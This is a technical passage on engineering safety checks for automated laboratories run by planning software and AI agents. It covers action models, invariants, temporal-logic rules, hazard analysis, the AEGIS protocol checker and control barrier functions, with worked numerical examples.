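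Durations also let a model describe overlapping actions. Planning software typically splits each durative action into two instantaneous ones, its start and its end, which *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking* (2021) calls "snap actions". The planner then looks for a safe order of starts and ends. If a reagent must be pumped in while the vessel is hot, the plan must start the heater before the pump and stop the heater after the pump has stopped.

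Simple checks can also fail when actions overlap. Suppose the two pumps on the example bench are each commanded to deliver 15 ml into the same empty 20 ml vessel at 0.5 ml per second, and the second pump starts five seconds after the first. If the software records the volume only when a pump finishes, its record still shows an empty vessel at five seconds, and the second command passes. The command also passes if the software updates the volume continuously, because at five seconds the vessel holds 2.5 ml and has room for 17.5 ml. In both cases, the vessel starts to overflow 22.5 seconds after the first pump starts.

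One solution is to reserve the space at the start. The first command immediately reduces the free volume from 20 ml to 5 ml, and the software refuses the second. Another solution is to predict the result of both flows before allowing the second pump to start. Reserving is simpler and also works for other things two actions might both need, such as an arm or a place in a rack.

### Delays and completion signals

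In PDDL2.1, an action's immediate changes can happen only at its start or its end. Suppose the dosing device spends 10 seconds zeroing its balance, drops the powder, and then waits 20 seconds for a steady reading. The powder is in the vessel from the tenth second, but in the description it can arrive only at the beginning or after 30 seconds.

An author can get around this by splitting the action into smaller ones. *The Case for Durative Actions* (2011) calls that exceptionally cumbersome and points out that an agent may not be able to control the parts separately. This is a problem for laboratory equipment because many instruments run a whole built-in program on one command. If the program is modelled as three small actions, a planner might schedule something between them, but the instrument will not pause for it.

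*The Power of Modeling* (2011) takes nearly the opposite view of the language. It also notes that PDDL2.1 left out effects at several future times, but it argues that conditions at the end of an action and throughout it are generally unnecessary, because its author had modelled all the planning problems without them. For the dosing device, the start of the action could make the door unavailable to other commands, and the end could release it. This works equally well for planning, but it would not protect against a person opening the door by hand. If "the door is closed" is a condition throughout the action, software can keep testing it against a sensor for the full 30 seconds.

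A fixed duration is often a guess. Dosing might take 30 seconds with a free-flowing powder and two minutes with a sticky one. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a control system in which every action has preconditions, a list of the resources it needs and a completion signal. The software uses these to arrange actions in a graph that shows which must finish before others can begin. It also records waiting times and the delay of each measurement. With a completion signal, the arm can wait until the device reports that it has finished. Each action's description still needs a maximum time, because a jammed device may never send the signal.

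### Actions with uncertain results

A gripper that reaches for a vial may close on nothing. To allow for this, eff(*a*, *s*) can be a set of possible states instead of a single state. After the command, the vial is either in the gripper or still in the rack. The software tracks both possibilities and allows the next action only if its precondition holds in both. Carrying the vial into the dosing device requires the vial to be in the gripper, so the software blocks that action until a sensor confirms that it is.

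If the agent doesn't measure whether each pick worked, the number of possible outcomes doubles with every pick, reaching 1,024 after ten picks of ten different vials. If each pick works 98% of the time, the chance that all ten worked is about 82%.

If a laboratory applied the rule strictly, it would stop almost every action, because no sensor can completely rule out a failure. The laboratory therefore has to accept some probability of error, as in the earlier example of the camera and the gripper.

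Listing the likely failures also prevents unnecessary stops. RABIT predicts a single state and treats any other as a malfunction. If the gripper sensor works and each pick has a 2% chance of failing, about 64% of 50-pick experiments would stop at least once. If the model included "vial still in the rack" as a known outcome, the software could distinguish this routine failure from a broken arm.

### Language models that write the descriptions

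Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models are good at stating goals but much less reliable at describing actions. This matters because hours of data entry are an obvious job to give them. The tests mostly use standard planning problems rather than laboratory tasks.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested six models on translating only the goal of a task. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some goals could not be expressed in the format provided, but the models sometimes produced a translation anyway. Gemini did this least often, in two cases. In a laboratory, such a translation could be worse than an error message, because the software would then pursue a goal that nobody had set.

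Full descriptions are harder for language models to write. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a language model writes the actions and the problem, then corrects them using feedback. A model from Google's Gemma family produced valid syntax in 92.5% of cases, compared with 37.7% for GLM 4.7 Flash and 6.6% for Llama 4 Scout. The weaker models often repeated the same invalid correction until they ran out of attempts. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), GLM-5 solved 47–55% of planning tasks by writing PDDL. Qwen3-Coder solved fewer than 8%, often failing because it wrote Python instead.

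Syntax errors are the less dangerous kind, because the planning software rejects the file. Every failure in *AlgoPilot* resulted in a missing file or no plan, and none came from a valid plan that was wrong. That is encouraging, but a benchmark problem normally states all the rules that matter, whereas someone describing a laboratory bench to a model may not think to mention that the door is made of glass.

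Models have also left out conditions they were given. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) tested them on planning both a robot's steps and its movements. When models had to write the planning problem themselves, some ignored the key requirement that movements be free of collisions. When models wrote plans directly, many errors were missed preconditions, such as trying to pick up an object before moving to it. Adding geometric details to the prompt made this worse in models that answer without reasoning first, and a description of a real bench would contain many such details.

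A model's own explanation is not a dependable check on its work. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), models simplified existing descriptions, and the reasons they gave sometimes did not match what they had written. Automatic checks can help with form. *SPAR* (2025) sorts and corrects errors in descriptions for aerial robots, such as an object of the wrong type or a misused relation. But a file can pass all of these checks and still lack a line it needs, such as the one about the door.

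Turning a written rule into one of a limited set of checks may be safer than writing a whole model, because there is less to make up. *LabGuard* supports such a set, including checks for incompatible mixtures, overflow, temperature limits, required order, protective equipment and waste. However, this approach leaves out any hazard that does not fit one of the supported checks.

Software can also improve a description by trying it out. *PSALM-V* (2025) gives a language model the current guess at an action's preconditions and effects, and the record of a plan that ran, and asks it to add what is missing and correct what is wrong. On the real bench, the arm might have to hit the door once before the model learned that the door must be open, so it is better to do this in a simulator or in a mock-up like the Hein Lab's, where the devices are cardboard or toys.

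Staff can test a finished description without moving any equipment. They take a script that works, delete one command at a time and run the checks on what remains. For the dosing sequence, a good description gives these results:

| Deleted command | Where the check fails |
|---|---|
| Open door | Step 2, because the door is closed |
| Carry vessel in | Step 3, because the arm is outside |
| Put vessel down | Step 6, because the device is empty |
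| Withdraw arm | Step 5, because the arm is inside |
| Close door | Step 6, because the door is open |
| Dose 8 mg | Nowhere; the vessel stays empty |

If a language model had left "door open" out of step 2, deleting the first command would produce a failure at step 4 instead, when the arm tries to withdraw through a closed door, and on real equipment the glass would already be broken by then. A person who knows the bench should review the results, because a model that omitted the condition from the description may well miss it again.

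## Conditions that must hold throughout an experiment

More than one action can break a rule such as "the powder is never above 80 °C". The heater can break it, and so can the arm, by setting the vessel down on a plate that is still hot from the last run. If engineers write the rule only as a precondition of heating, the check will allow the arm's move. Writing it as an invariant means they have to test every action against it.

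### What the conditions protect

| What it protects | A statement that software can check |
|---|---|
| People | While anyone is within 1 m of the arm, the arm moves no faster than 0.25 m/s |
| Equipment | Every motor stays within its travel limits |
| Containment | No vessel holds more than its maximum fill |
| Chemical compatibility | No container holds both hydrochloric acid and bleach, which together give off chlorine gas |
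| Sample identity and cleanliness | No two samples are in the same section of tubing at once |
| Conservation of material | The liquid that has left the stock bottle equals the liquid in the vessels and the waste, to within 2 mL |

Travel limits are probably the easiest of these conditions to enforce, because a single controller has all the data needed to check them. *APEXA* (2026) describes agents that automate work at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. Before any motor moves, server code checks the limit switches, the permitted range, the speed, how long the motor will run, and whether a single move covers more than half of the range. The language model cannot skip these checks, because they run after it has issued the command.

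Spills are harder to detect because the laser scanners and force sensors usually fitted to mobile robots miss small chemical hazards in their path, such as a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle (*PREVENT*, 2025). The system cannot enforce a rule that the robot's path must be dry without a camera or another sensor that can detect spills.

The tubing rule in the table comes from *Parallel multi-droplet platform for reaction kinetics and optimization*, which describes a machine that runs each reaction in its own droplet. The paper defines a collision as any time when different droplets occupy the same section of hardware. Software can check the schedule for collisions before any liquid moves.

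Conservation of liquid differs from the other conditions because no action can make liquid vanish. If the stock bottle has lost 100 mL while the vessels have gained 88 mL and the waste has gained 5 mL, the other 7 mL has leaked or evaporated, or a reading is wrong. The software should stop relying on its volume figures until someone finds the cause.

### Proving that a condition always holds

Nobody can test every sequence of actions. With 40 possible actions, there are about 10¹⁶ sequences of ten. A standard proof from computer science avoids this by looking at each action once. It has two parts:

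1. The condition holds in the starting state.
2. Every permitted action that starts in a state where the condition holds leaves it true.

In the earlier notation, with *s*₀ as the starting state:

inv(*s*₀), and if inv(*s*) and pre(*a*, *s*) then inv(eff(*a*, *s*))

If both parts are true, the condition holds after the first action, therefore after the second, and so on for any sequence. A failed proof usually points to a missing precondition. For the powder rule, the proof fails at "put the vessel on the heater", and adding the precondition "the plate is below 80 °C" fixes that step.

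Part 2 applies to every action. For example, heating can break a rule about the volume in a vessel even when no pump is running, because water expands by about 2.7% between 20 °C and 80 °C. Over that range, 440 mL of water expands to about 452 mL.

For software, these two parts are enough. On equipment, the condition must also hold during an action and through changes that nobody commanded, such as a leaking valve or a power cut. No proof can cover every such change, so engineers have to write down which ones they have considered. *Safe-SDL* calls it "forward invariance" when a system that starts in a safe set of states stays there. For continuous quantities such as temperature, it relies on control barrier functions, which correct commands as the state nears a limit.

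### Two pumps and a 450 mL vessel

The proof shows why reserving space kept two pumps from overfilling the 20 mL vessel in the earlier example. Suppose a larger vessel holds 400 mL and must never hold more than 450 mL, and two pumps each receive a command to add 40 mL. If the software checks each command against the current 400 mL, both pass, but together they bring the vessel to 480 mL.

The vessel contains 400 mL and must never contain more than 450 mL. Just after the software starts the second pump, the volume is still 400 mL, so the condition holds. The volume exceeds 450 mL later, as the pumps deliver the liquid that the software has already told them to add.

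The remedy is to track that liquid as well. Let *R* be the committed volume, which pumps have been told to deliver but have not delivered yet. The new condition is

*V* + *R* ≤ 450

| Event | *V* (mL) | *R* (mL) | *V* + *R* (mL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 0 | 400 | |
| Pump 1 asks to add 40 mL | 400 | 40 | 440 | Accepted |
| Pump 2 asks to add 40 mL | 400 | 80 | 480 | Refused, so *R* stays at 40 |
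| Pump 1 is halfway | 420 | 20 | 440 | |
| Pump 1 has finished | 440 | 0 | 440 | |

While liquid flows, *V* rises exactly as fast as *R* falls, so their sum stays the same and the condition holds during the action too. Since *R* is never negative, *V* can't exceed 450 mL.

Next, suppose the level sensor can be wrong by up to 10 mL in either direction. If the reading is *M*, the true volume could be as high as *M* + 10. The software has to allow for the worst case:

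*M* + 10 + *R* ≤ 450, so *M* + *R* ≤ 440

With a reading of 400 mL, the first addition of 40 mL still passes, but it reaches the limit exactly. If the pumps can also deliver 2% too much, the addition might be 40.8 mL, so the software should refuse it. The largest safe addition is then 40/1.02, or about 39.2 mL.

The margin needed depends on whether 10 mL is the largest possible error or just a typical one. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mL, about 16% of readings will be more than 10 mL too low. For only 1 in 1,000 readings to be too low by more than the margin, the margin must be about 31 mL, and then even the first addition fails.

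The level reading and *R*, the volume still to be pumped, must describe the same moment. Suppose the software reads a level of 400 mL with 40 mL still to be pumped, but looks up *R* after 20 mL of that has flowed. It will then calculate a total of 420 mL instead of 440 mL. It is safer to keep the full 40 mL reserved until the pump has finished and a new level reading has arrived. A lost reply from the pump then does no harm, because the reservation stays in place.

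*Safe-SDL* instead proposes locking the vessel until the first addition is complete. The second command has to wait, and then fails because the vessel already holds 440 mL. Locking is easier to implement correctly, but it stops two pumps from filling the vessel at the same time even when there is plenty of room.

### The operational design domain

A laboratory has many such conditions, and together they mark out where its equipment is supposed to work. Engineers call this the operational design domain. The term is common in work on self-driving cars, where, according to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), it typically covers road types, speed ranges and environmental conditions. *Safe-SDL* writes a laboratory's domain as a set of constraints on the state:

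*C* = {*x* ∈ *X* : *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0, *i* = 1, …, *m*}

Here *x* is the state written as a list of numbers, *X* is the set of all possible states, and *m* is the number of constraints. Each function *c*ᵢ is zero or negative when the state meets requirement *i*. For the vessel above, four of them might be:

- *c*₁ = *V* + *R* − 450, for the volume in mL
- *c*₂ = *T* − 80, for the powder's temperature in °C
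- *c*₃ = 20 − *d*, where *d* is the distance in mm between the arm and the nearest glassware
- *c*₄ = 1 if a solvent vessel is open while the fume hood is off, and 0 otherwise

If the committed total is 430 mL, the powder is at 85 °C, the arm is 50 mm away and the hood is running, the values are −20, 5, −30 and 0. Only the temperature puts the state outside the domain.

Some constraints apply to the whole building. For example, *Safe-SDL* suggests encoding fire-code limits on the quantity of stored chemicals. No single device could check such a limit, because the total depends on what is in every cabinet and on every bench.

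Nobody has shown that the equipment is safe outside the domain, but being there does not mean that harm has occurred. Equipment inside the domain can also soon leave it. For example, powder at 79 °C on a plate at 120 °C meets the temperature constraint but will soon violate it. *Safe-SDL* therefore also defines a "safety envelope", the set of states from which the system is guaranteed to stay inside the domain.

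### Order and deadlines

The formula for the domain describes one moment, but many laboratory rules are about order or time. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. "Samples return to the incubator within ten minutes" becomes

□(out → ◇[0,10] in)

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its brackets means "at some point in the next 0 to 10 minutes". A rule about order needs no time limit. For example, "A pipette tip that has touched DNA never touches a control sample" becomes □(DNA → □ not control), applied to each tip. Linear temporal logic, the version most common in robot planning, can express this rule but not the one with the 10-minute limit. *Time Window Temporal Logic* (2016) explains that linear temporal logic has no explicit time limits, which later versions such as metric and signal temporal logic add.

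Writing a rule this precisely can expose a loophole. An agent could take the cells out for nine minutes, put them back for one, and repeat this all day. Every trip would meet the deadline, but the cells would spend 90% of their time in the cold. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes a rule that closes a similar loophole. A robot may carry a heavy object for at most two minutes, and must then leave its arm unused for thirty seconds so that it cools down. The cells similarly need a minimum time in the incubator between trips.

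Deadlines also change what a safety check should do. If cells may spend at most ten minutes outside the incubator, then after four minutes the rule has been neither kept nor broken. An alarm at ten minutes comes too late, so if the return trip takes 90 seconds, the software has to start it by 8 minutes 30 seconds. Refusing commands, the usual response to danger, would leave the cells outside. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds more generally that systems that block unsafe actions do not automatically bring the task to a safe end. The software should therefore reserve the arm for the return trip before the cells leave the incubator.

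Signal temporal logic can also measure how close a rule is to being broken. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes a monitor that requires temperature, contact force and the distance to glassware to stay within limits for a whole period. It divides each margin, the distance between a reading and its limit, by a fixed scale and takes the smallest result. If the temperature is 6 °C below its limit on a scale of 10 °C, and the force is 1 newton below its limit on a scale of 5 newtons, the scaled margins are 0.6 and 0.2, so force is more urgent. The monitor blocks actions when the smallest scaled margin falls below a set value or when a reading is stale, and it keeps running while the laboratory waits for a reaction. Its developers have not yet tested it for safety on hardware, where a limit could also be broken between two readings.

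Chemists who review these rules may not want to read formulas. *Conditional Timed Partial Orders* (2026) instead uses a diagram of events with clocks attached. In its example, a hospital robot's first event starts a clock. One later event must happen before the clock reaches 15, and another before it reaches 60.

Time limits can also affect an experiment's design. *Optimization of robotic liquid handling as a capacitated vehicle routing problem* reports that pipetting complex polymer blends often took longer than sensitive reagents such as enzymes could last, which was a key reason for limiting each blend to four components. In the laboratory scheduler of *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (2026), reactions that overlap on the same heater block must end together, so an agent that shortens one must also change the others.

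### AEGIS: rules for a particular assay

The conditions so far protect people, equipment and materials, but an experiment can meet all of them and still produce useless results. In PCR, which copies DNA until there is enough to detect, biologists include a control with every ingredient except the sample DNA. A signal in the control reveals contamination. If a robot uses the same pipette tip for the sample DNA and then for the control, it can carry DNA into the control. The run will finish without an error, but the results will be unreliable.

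AEGIS, which Setty and colleagues presented in July 2026, checks for this kind of mistake before a run. Its 22 rules span five families of laboratory procedure and cover contamination, the order of wells, missing steps, and liquids from the wrong source. A language model receives the rules, a guide to the robot's commands, and the robot's program. It identifies the type of experiment, checks the program against each rule, and lists any wells that break one.

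The test set had 24 programs. Setty and colleagues put one error into each of 13. Two of the other 11, both from Opentrons' own tutorials, turned out to reuse a tip wrongly, though the researchers had believed all 11 were correct. The set therefore had 15 faulty programs and 9 correct ones.

| Method | Faulty programs missed (of 15) | Correct programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the rules (five models) | 0 | 1 to 3 |
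| Language model without the rules (same five) | 0 | 3 to 8 |
| Fixed text patterns, no language model | 5 | 2 |

The usual score, F1, combines missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. With the written rules, the best three models, including a free open-weight one, scored 0.968. The fixed patterns scored 0.741. The rules mostly reduced false alarms, since the models found every error without them. Even with the rules, the weakest model flagged a third of the correct programs.

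All 13 planted errors were detected, but each broke a rule that was already in the database. Setty and colleagues say the test measures coverage of those rules, not the ability to find unfamiliar errors. Thirteen detections in 13 trials are also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 21%, using the earlier formula for clean runs.

AEGIS also monitors the run, because a correct program can still go wrong on the robot. A webcam takes four pictures of the pipette tip during each transfer, and software compares them with the 26 normal transfers it was trained on. In recorded tests, the software caught 23 of 36 failures (64%) and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells. It caught only 1 of 6 air bubbles.

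The software raises too many false alarms to be allowed to stop the robot by itself. In live runs, it flags suspicious wells for a vision-language model, which decides whether to pause.

| Planted failure, five live runs each | Suspicious wells go to the model | Every well goes to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dose of red dye | 3 of 5 caught | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dose of yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
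| Partial dose of water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Nothing drawn up (red dye) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip (red dye) | 5 of 5 | Not run |

Water is nearly invisible in a clear tip, which is a serious limitation because many laboratory liquids are colourless. The robot also took about 13 seconds to stop after a failed dose. If a program uses one tip for several wells, the next well may already be contaminated by then.

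### Where the rules come from

Setty and colleagues could write their rules from well-known biology, but for a new bench, engineers can start with a hazard analysis. One common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (2022) describes as one of the most structured techniques available. A team goes through the process and asks what would happen if each quantity deviated from its intended value, using prompts such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pump, considering "more flow" leads the team to the volume limit. "Reverse flow" is a less obvious hazard. Reagent could run back up the tube and spoil the stock bottle, so the bench needs a rule that the vessel's pressure must never exceed the bottle's while the valve between them is open.

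Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from commands instead. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that it looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly, which is exactly what went wrong with the two pumps. The team considers what happens if a command comes when it shouldn't, doesn't come, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong time. Here is how that might look for "close the door" on the dosing device:

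| Deviation | What could happen | Resulting condition |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be | The door closes on the arm | The door never moves while the arm is inside |
| Not given | Powder escapes during dosing | The door is closed whenever the device doses |
| Too late | Dosing starts while the door is still moving | A sensor confirms "closed" before dosing starts |
| Lasts too long | The motor keeps pushing against an obstacle | The closing force stays below a set limit |

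Wattoo and colleagues reached similar door rules for RABIT by talking to chemists and studying recorded commands. The structured method takes more time but depends less on what people happen to remember. It still depends on people, and Contessotto (2024), in *Towards phenomena-based HAZOP support*, notes that manual HAZOP studies can be slow and subjective and can overlook hazards.

Accidents reveal the need for rules that nobody had thought of. *Safe-SDL* lists overheated reactions, robot collisions, misidentified materials and lapses in biological containment, and traces such incidents to gaps in the domain, missing sensors or poor checks on procedures. In one case, an automated synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued with the wrong material. The laboratory then added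 a second method of analysis that does not rely on mass. The general rule is that two different kinds of measurement must agree on what a product is before the next reaction uses it.

### How to find what is missing

Any of these sources can leave something out, and *LabGuard* is a rare paper that measures how much. Its developers collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical databases, reference works and experts, and sorted them into 15 types that software can check. They then replayed 70 unsafe situations. Even when people translated every rule perfectly, the checks caught only 54. The other 16 (23%) needed types of check that did not exist, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction. When a language model translated the rules, the checks caught 41.

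All of this took place in simulation, and the developers wrote the unsafe situations themselves. Any hazard they didn't think of would be missing from both the rules and the test, so the true gap may be larger than 23%.

A laboratory can estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing. Four is probably an underestimate, because both teams will notice the obvious hazards and may overlook the same obscure ones.

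Conservation checks help in a different way, because they can reveal faults that nobody predicted. The 7 mL loss described earlier could have come from a cracked tube, a loose fitting or a cause that nobody had listed.

### The objection that no list is complete

A proof shows only that the listed conditions hold, so an accident can still come from a condition that nobody listed. The 16 missed situations in *LabGuard* support this point. Engineers can, however, make such an omission less likely to cause an accident.

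The software can use conservative defaults, treating an unknown substance as incompatible with everything and a missing reading as a failed check. This works well for routine tests but badly for discovering new materials, where the compatibility of many mixtures is unknown and the software would refuse most of the interesting experiments. Refusing an action can also cause harm, as it did to the cells outside the incubator.

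A narrow domain is often better. A bench that handles only water-based solutions below 50 °C, in volumes under 1 mL, has fewer hazards to list, and any that people miss will usually be minor. A drop of buffer spilled on the deck can be wiped up, but spilling 400 mL of flammable solvent could burn down the room. *Safe-SDL* recommends a similar approach for high-energy work, limiting the total energy that a process could release. The drawback is that the bench can do less, and an agent will eventually propose something outside the domain.

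Another approach is to use several layers of protection. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes four for microscopes: checks on the form and range of a command, hardware interlocks, operator approval, and facility policies. Its developers have built only the first, and they state that it does not amount to instrument safety.

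Layered checks help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous commands. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous commands will get past both. But if half of each check's misses come from the same incorrect volume in the state record, about 5% will get past both, and a third check that reads the same record would barely reduce that. Asking one model the same question several times has a similar weakness. When Setty and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated calls, the calls tended to make the same mistakes, and the majority sometimes outvoted the one correct answer.

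The most useful extra layer is therefore one that uses none of the same information. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a relief valve on a pressure vessel, which opens at a set pressure whatever the control software is doing. For the two pumps, a float switch could cut their power when the liquid reaches 450 mL. A tray under the vessel is cruder still but would catch the overflow whether the cause was a second pump, a bad reading or something nobody had listed.

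## Keeping temperature, pressure and motion within limits

When the power to a heater is cut, the temperature keeps rising because the hot plate goes on warming the vessel, whereas a pump stops moving liquid almost at once. A check on the *setpoint*, the target value in a command, does not account for this continued heating. If the limit is 80 °C, the command "Heat to 80 °C" passes even if the plate will heat the powder to 90 °C.

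Pressure and motion have the same problem. Suppose a sealed vessel may hold at most 2.2 bar, and an agent fills it with dry gas to 2.0 bar at 20 °C. If the heater then warms the gas to 80 °C, the pressure reaches 2.4 bar, even though the valve has stayed shut. An arm needs room to brake, so a stop command can come too late to keep it from hitting the glass door.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car is still within its limits because it has not hit anything, but no command can prevent the crash. The paper therefore defines a smaller *safe set*, like the safety envelope described earlier, that leaves out such states.

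### How fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function turns a limit on the state into a limit on the command. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) starts from a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive when the state *x* is safe and negative when it is not. For the powder, *h* = 80 − *T*, the number of degrees left before the limit.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved, roughly, that a system that starts safe stays safe if *h* is never falling at the moment it equals zero. A controller that used only this rule could run the heater at full power up to 80 °C, but would then have to cut the power at exactly the right instant. A stricter rule, that *h* may never fall, would forbid any heating at all. The modern condition lies between the two. It lets *h* fall, but more slowly as *h* gets smaller:

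d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

An engineer chooses the rate constant γ. If γ is 0.02 per second, a margin of 40 °C may shrink by up to 0.8 °C per second, a margin of 5 °C by up to 0.1 °C per second, and a margin of zero not at all. When the margin *h* shrinks as fast as the rule allows, it follows *h*(0)*e*^(−γ*t*), which approaches zero but never reaches it. The temperature therefore stays below the limit, as long as the equations are right and some available command always meets the condition.

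### The heater, worked through

Suppose the temperature of the vessel follows

d*T*/d*t* = −0.01(*T* − 20) + *u*

with *T* in °C, time in seconds and the heater's power *u* between 0 and 1. The first term is the heat lost to a room at 20 °C. At full power, the vessel would eventually settle at 120 °C.

Since *h* = 80 − *T*, the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises. The condition becomes

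−0.01(*T* − 20) + *u* ≤ 0.02(80 − *T*), so *u* ≤ 1.4 − 0.01*T*

| Temperature | Most power allowed | Fastest rise allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 1.00 | 0.80 °C per second |
| 60 °C | 0.80 | 0.40 °C per second |
| 75 °C | 0.65 | 0.10 °C per second |
| 80 °C | 0.60 | 0 |

If the agent requests full power at 75 °C, the software sends 0.65 instead. At 80 °C it allows at most 0.6, which exactly replaces the heat the vessel loses, so the temperature holds steady.

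The software starts to intervene at 40 °C, so the vessel takes 207 seconds to warm from 20 °C to 79 °C, compared with 89 seconds at full power. With γ at 0.1, the software would allow full power up to about 75.6 °C, and the vessel would reach 79 °C in 96 seconds. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter for industrial equipment in which a single parameter likewise sets how strongly the software intervenes.

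### Changing the command as little as possible

The software does not need to refuse the agent's request. It can look for the nearest command that meets the condition:

minimise (*u* − *u*_agent)², subject to *u* ≤ 1.4 − 0.01*T* and 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 1

With one heater, the optimisation returns the smaller of the request and the cap. It matters more when several devices affect the same limit. Suppose that at 75 °C the agent requests a heater power of 0.6 and a flow of reagent whose reaction would add 0.25 °C per second. Their total is 0.85, but the cap is 0.65, so the optimisation takes 0.1 from each, which is the change with the smallest sum of squares.

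*Safe-SDL* recommends this method for laboratories and claims that it preserves the scientific intent of the command. It might not in this example, because it cuts the reagent flow by 40%. Turning the heater down to 0.4 would be a larger change numerically but would leave the recipe intact. Engineers can give the reagent flow a higher weight in the optimisation, but they have to know that it matters more. The software should also report the change to the agent, which will otherwise draw conclusions from a heating rate that was never applied.

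### What breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that the equation is complete, so any effect the equation leaves out can invalidate it. Suppose the equation omits a reaction that adds 0.2 °C per second. With γ at 0.02, the temperature settles at 90 °C. With γ at 0.1, the software responds more sharply near the limit, and the temperature settles at 82 °C.

Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of the safe set, and that the same condition then drives it back. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied how well the method withstands errors in the equations. But a reaction that speeds up as it warms may be impossible to bring back. Suppose it heats the mixture by 0.3 °C per second at 70 °C, and this rate doubles with every further 10 °C. At 80 °C it adds 0.6 °C per second, exactly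 what the vessel loses. At 90 °C it adds 1.2 while the vessel loses only 0.7, so the mixture keeps getting hotter even with the heater off.

At that point the optimisation has no solution, because the heater can't remove heat. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this conflict between safety limits and what the equipment can do. It gives tests that can confirm in advance that a solution exists throughout a region of states. The tests are for systems with linear equations, so they don't directly apply to a reaction whose rate doubles every 10 °C.

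It is better to control how quickly the reagent goes in. *Safe-SDL* describes an agent that planned to add a catalyst all at once. A digital twin predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, the safety software rejected the command, and the agent then proposed adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper leaves results from real deployments to a future version, but the principle is sound. If a reagent can release enough heat to warm the mixture by 90 °C, adding it all at 75 °C could take the vessel to 165 °C. Spread over 30 minutes, the same heat would warm the mixture by an average of 0.05 °C per second, far less than the 0.55 °C per second that the vessel loses at 75 °C. This works only if each drop reacts as it arrives. If the vessel is too cold, the reagent can build up and then react all at once.

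A slow sensor causes a different failure. Suppose the thermometer's readings arrive 20 seconds late. With γ at 0.1, the software allows full power until the reading is 75.6 °C, but by then the vessel is at nearly 84 °C. With γ at 0.02, the software starts cutting power early enough to keep the vessel below 80 °C despite the delay. The larger γ is worse here, although it was better for the missing reaction, so engineers need to know which error is more likely.

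Heat stored in the plate breaks the guarantee because the power acts on the plate first and on the liquid later. Suppose the liquid is at 75 °C and the plate is at 150 °C, and the plate can store a quarter as much heat per degree as the liquid. If the power goes off and no heat escapes, both end up at (4 × 75 + 150)/5 = 90 °C. The remedy is to include the plate in the margin:

*h* = 80 − (4*T*_liquid + *T*_plate)/5

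When the liquid is at 75 °C, the plate may be no hotter than 100 °C. The arm needs the same kind of limit, because a motor's speed changes before its position does. The arm's margin should be its distance to the glass minus its stopping distance.

Finally, the computer can freeze. If it stops just after sending 0.65 at 75 °C, the heater stays at that power, and the powder passes 80 °C after 69 seconds. A watchdog circuit prevents this by cutting the power if the computer stops sending it a signal.

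### A snowman with a hot neck

The closest physical test of the heater example comes from a Disney robot. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking version of the film character, whose heavy head sits on a slim neck inside a costume. The small motors in the neck often overheated, so the researchers set a limit of 80 °C and modelled each motor's temperature with nearly the same equation as the heater's, with the square of the motor's torque replacing *u*. Over ten minutes of new data, the model's predictions were off by 1.87 °C on average.

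They then had the robot look up while slowly turning its head. Without the barrier condition, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to protect it. With the condition, the robot ran for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C over the last minute. The robot followed the intended motion slightly less closely as the motor neared its limit. The researchers had chosen γ so that a motor could meet the condition even at 85 °C, because it would cool fast enough if it produced no torque.

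However, Müller and colleagues used the condition only during training, as a penalty on the learned controller. While the robot is running, nothing corrects a command that breaks the condition. The test therefore shows that the condition can work on hardware, but doesn't guarantee that it will work on the next motion. An average over a minute can also hide a short peak.

Other work is more theoretical. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) applies barrier functions to four simulated rooms, two of which must stay at or below 26 °C. A simulation can reveal a mistake in the calculation, but it leaves out problems such as open windows and drifting thermometers unless someone adds them. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation for computers that can't solve the optimisation quickly enough, but their formal guarantee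 applies only to the exact version.

### A simple controller that takes over

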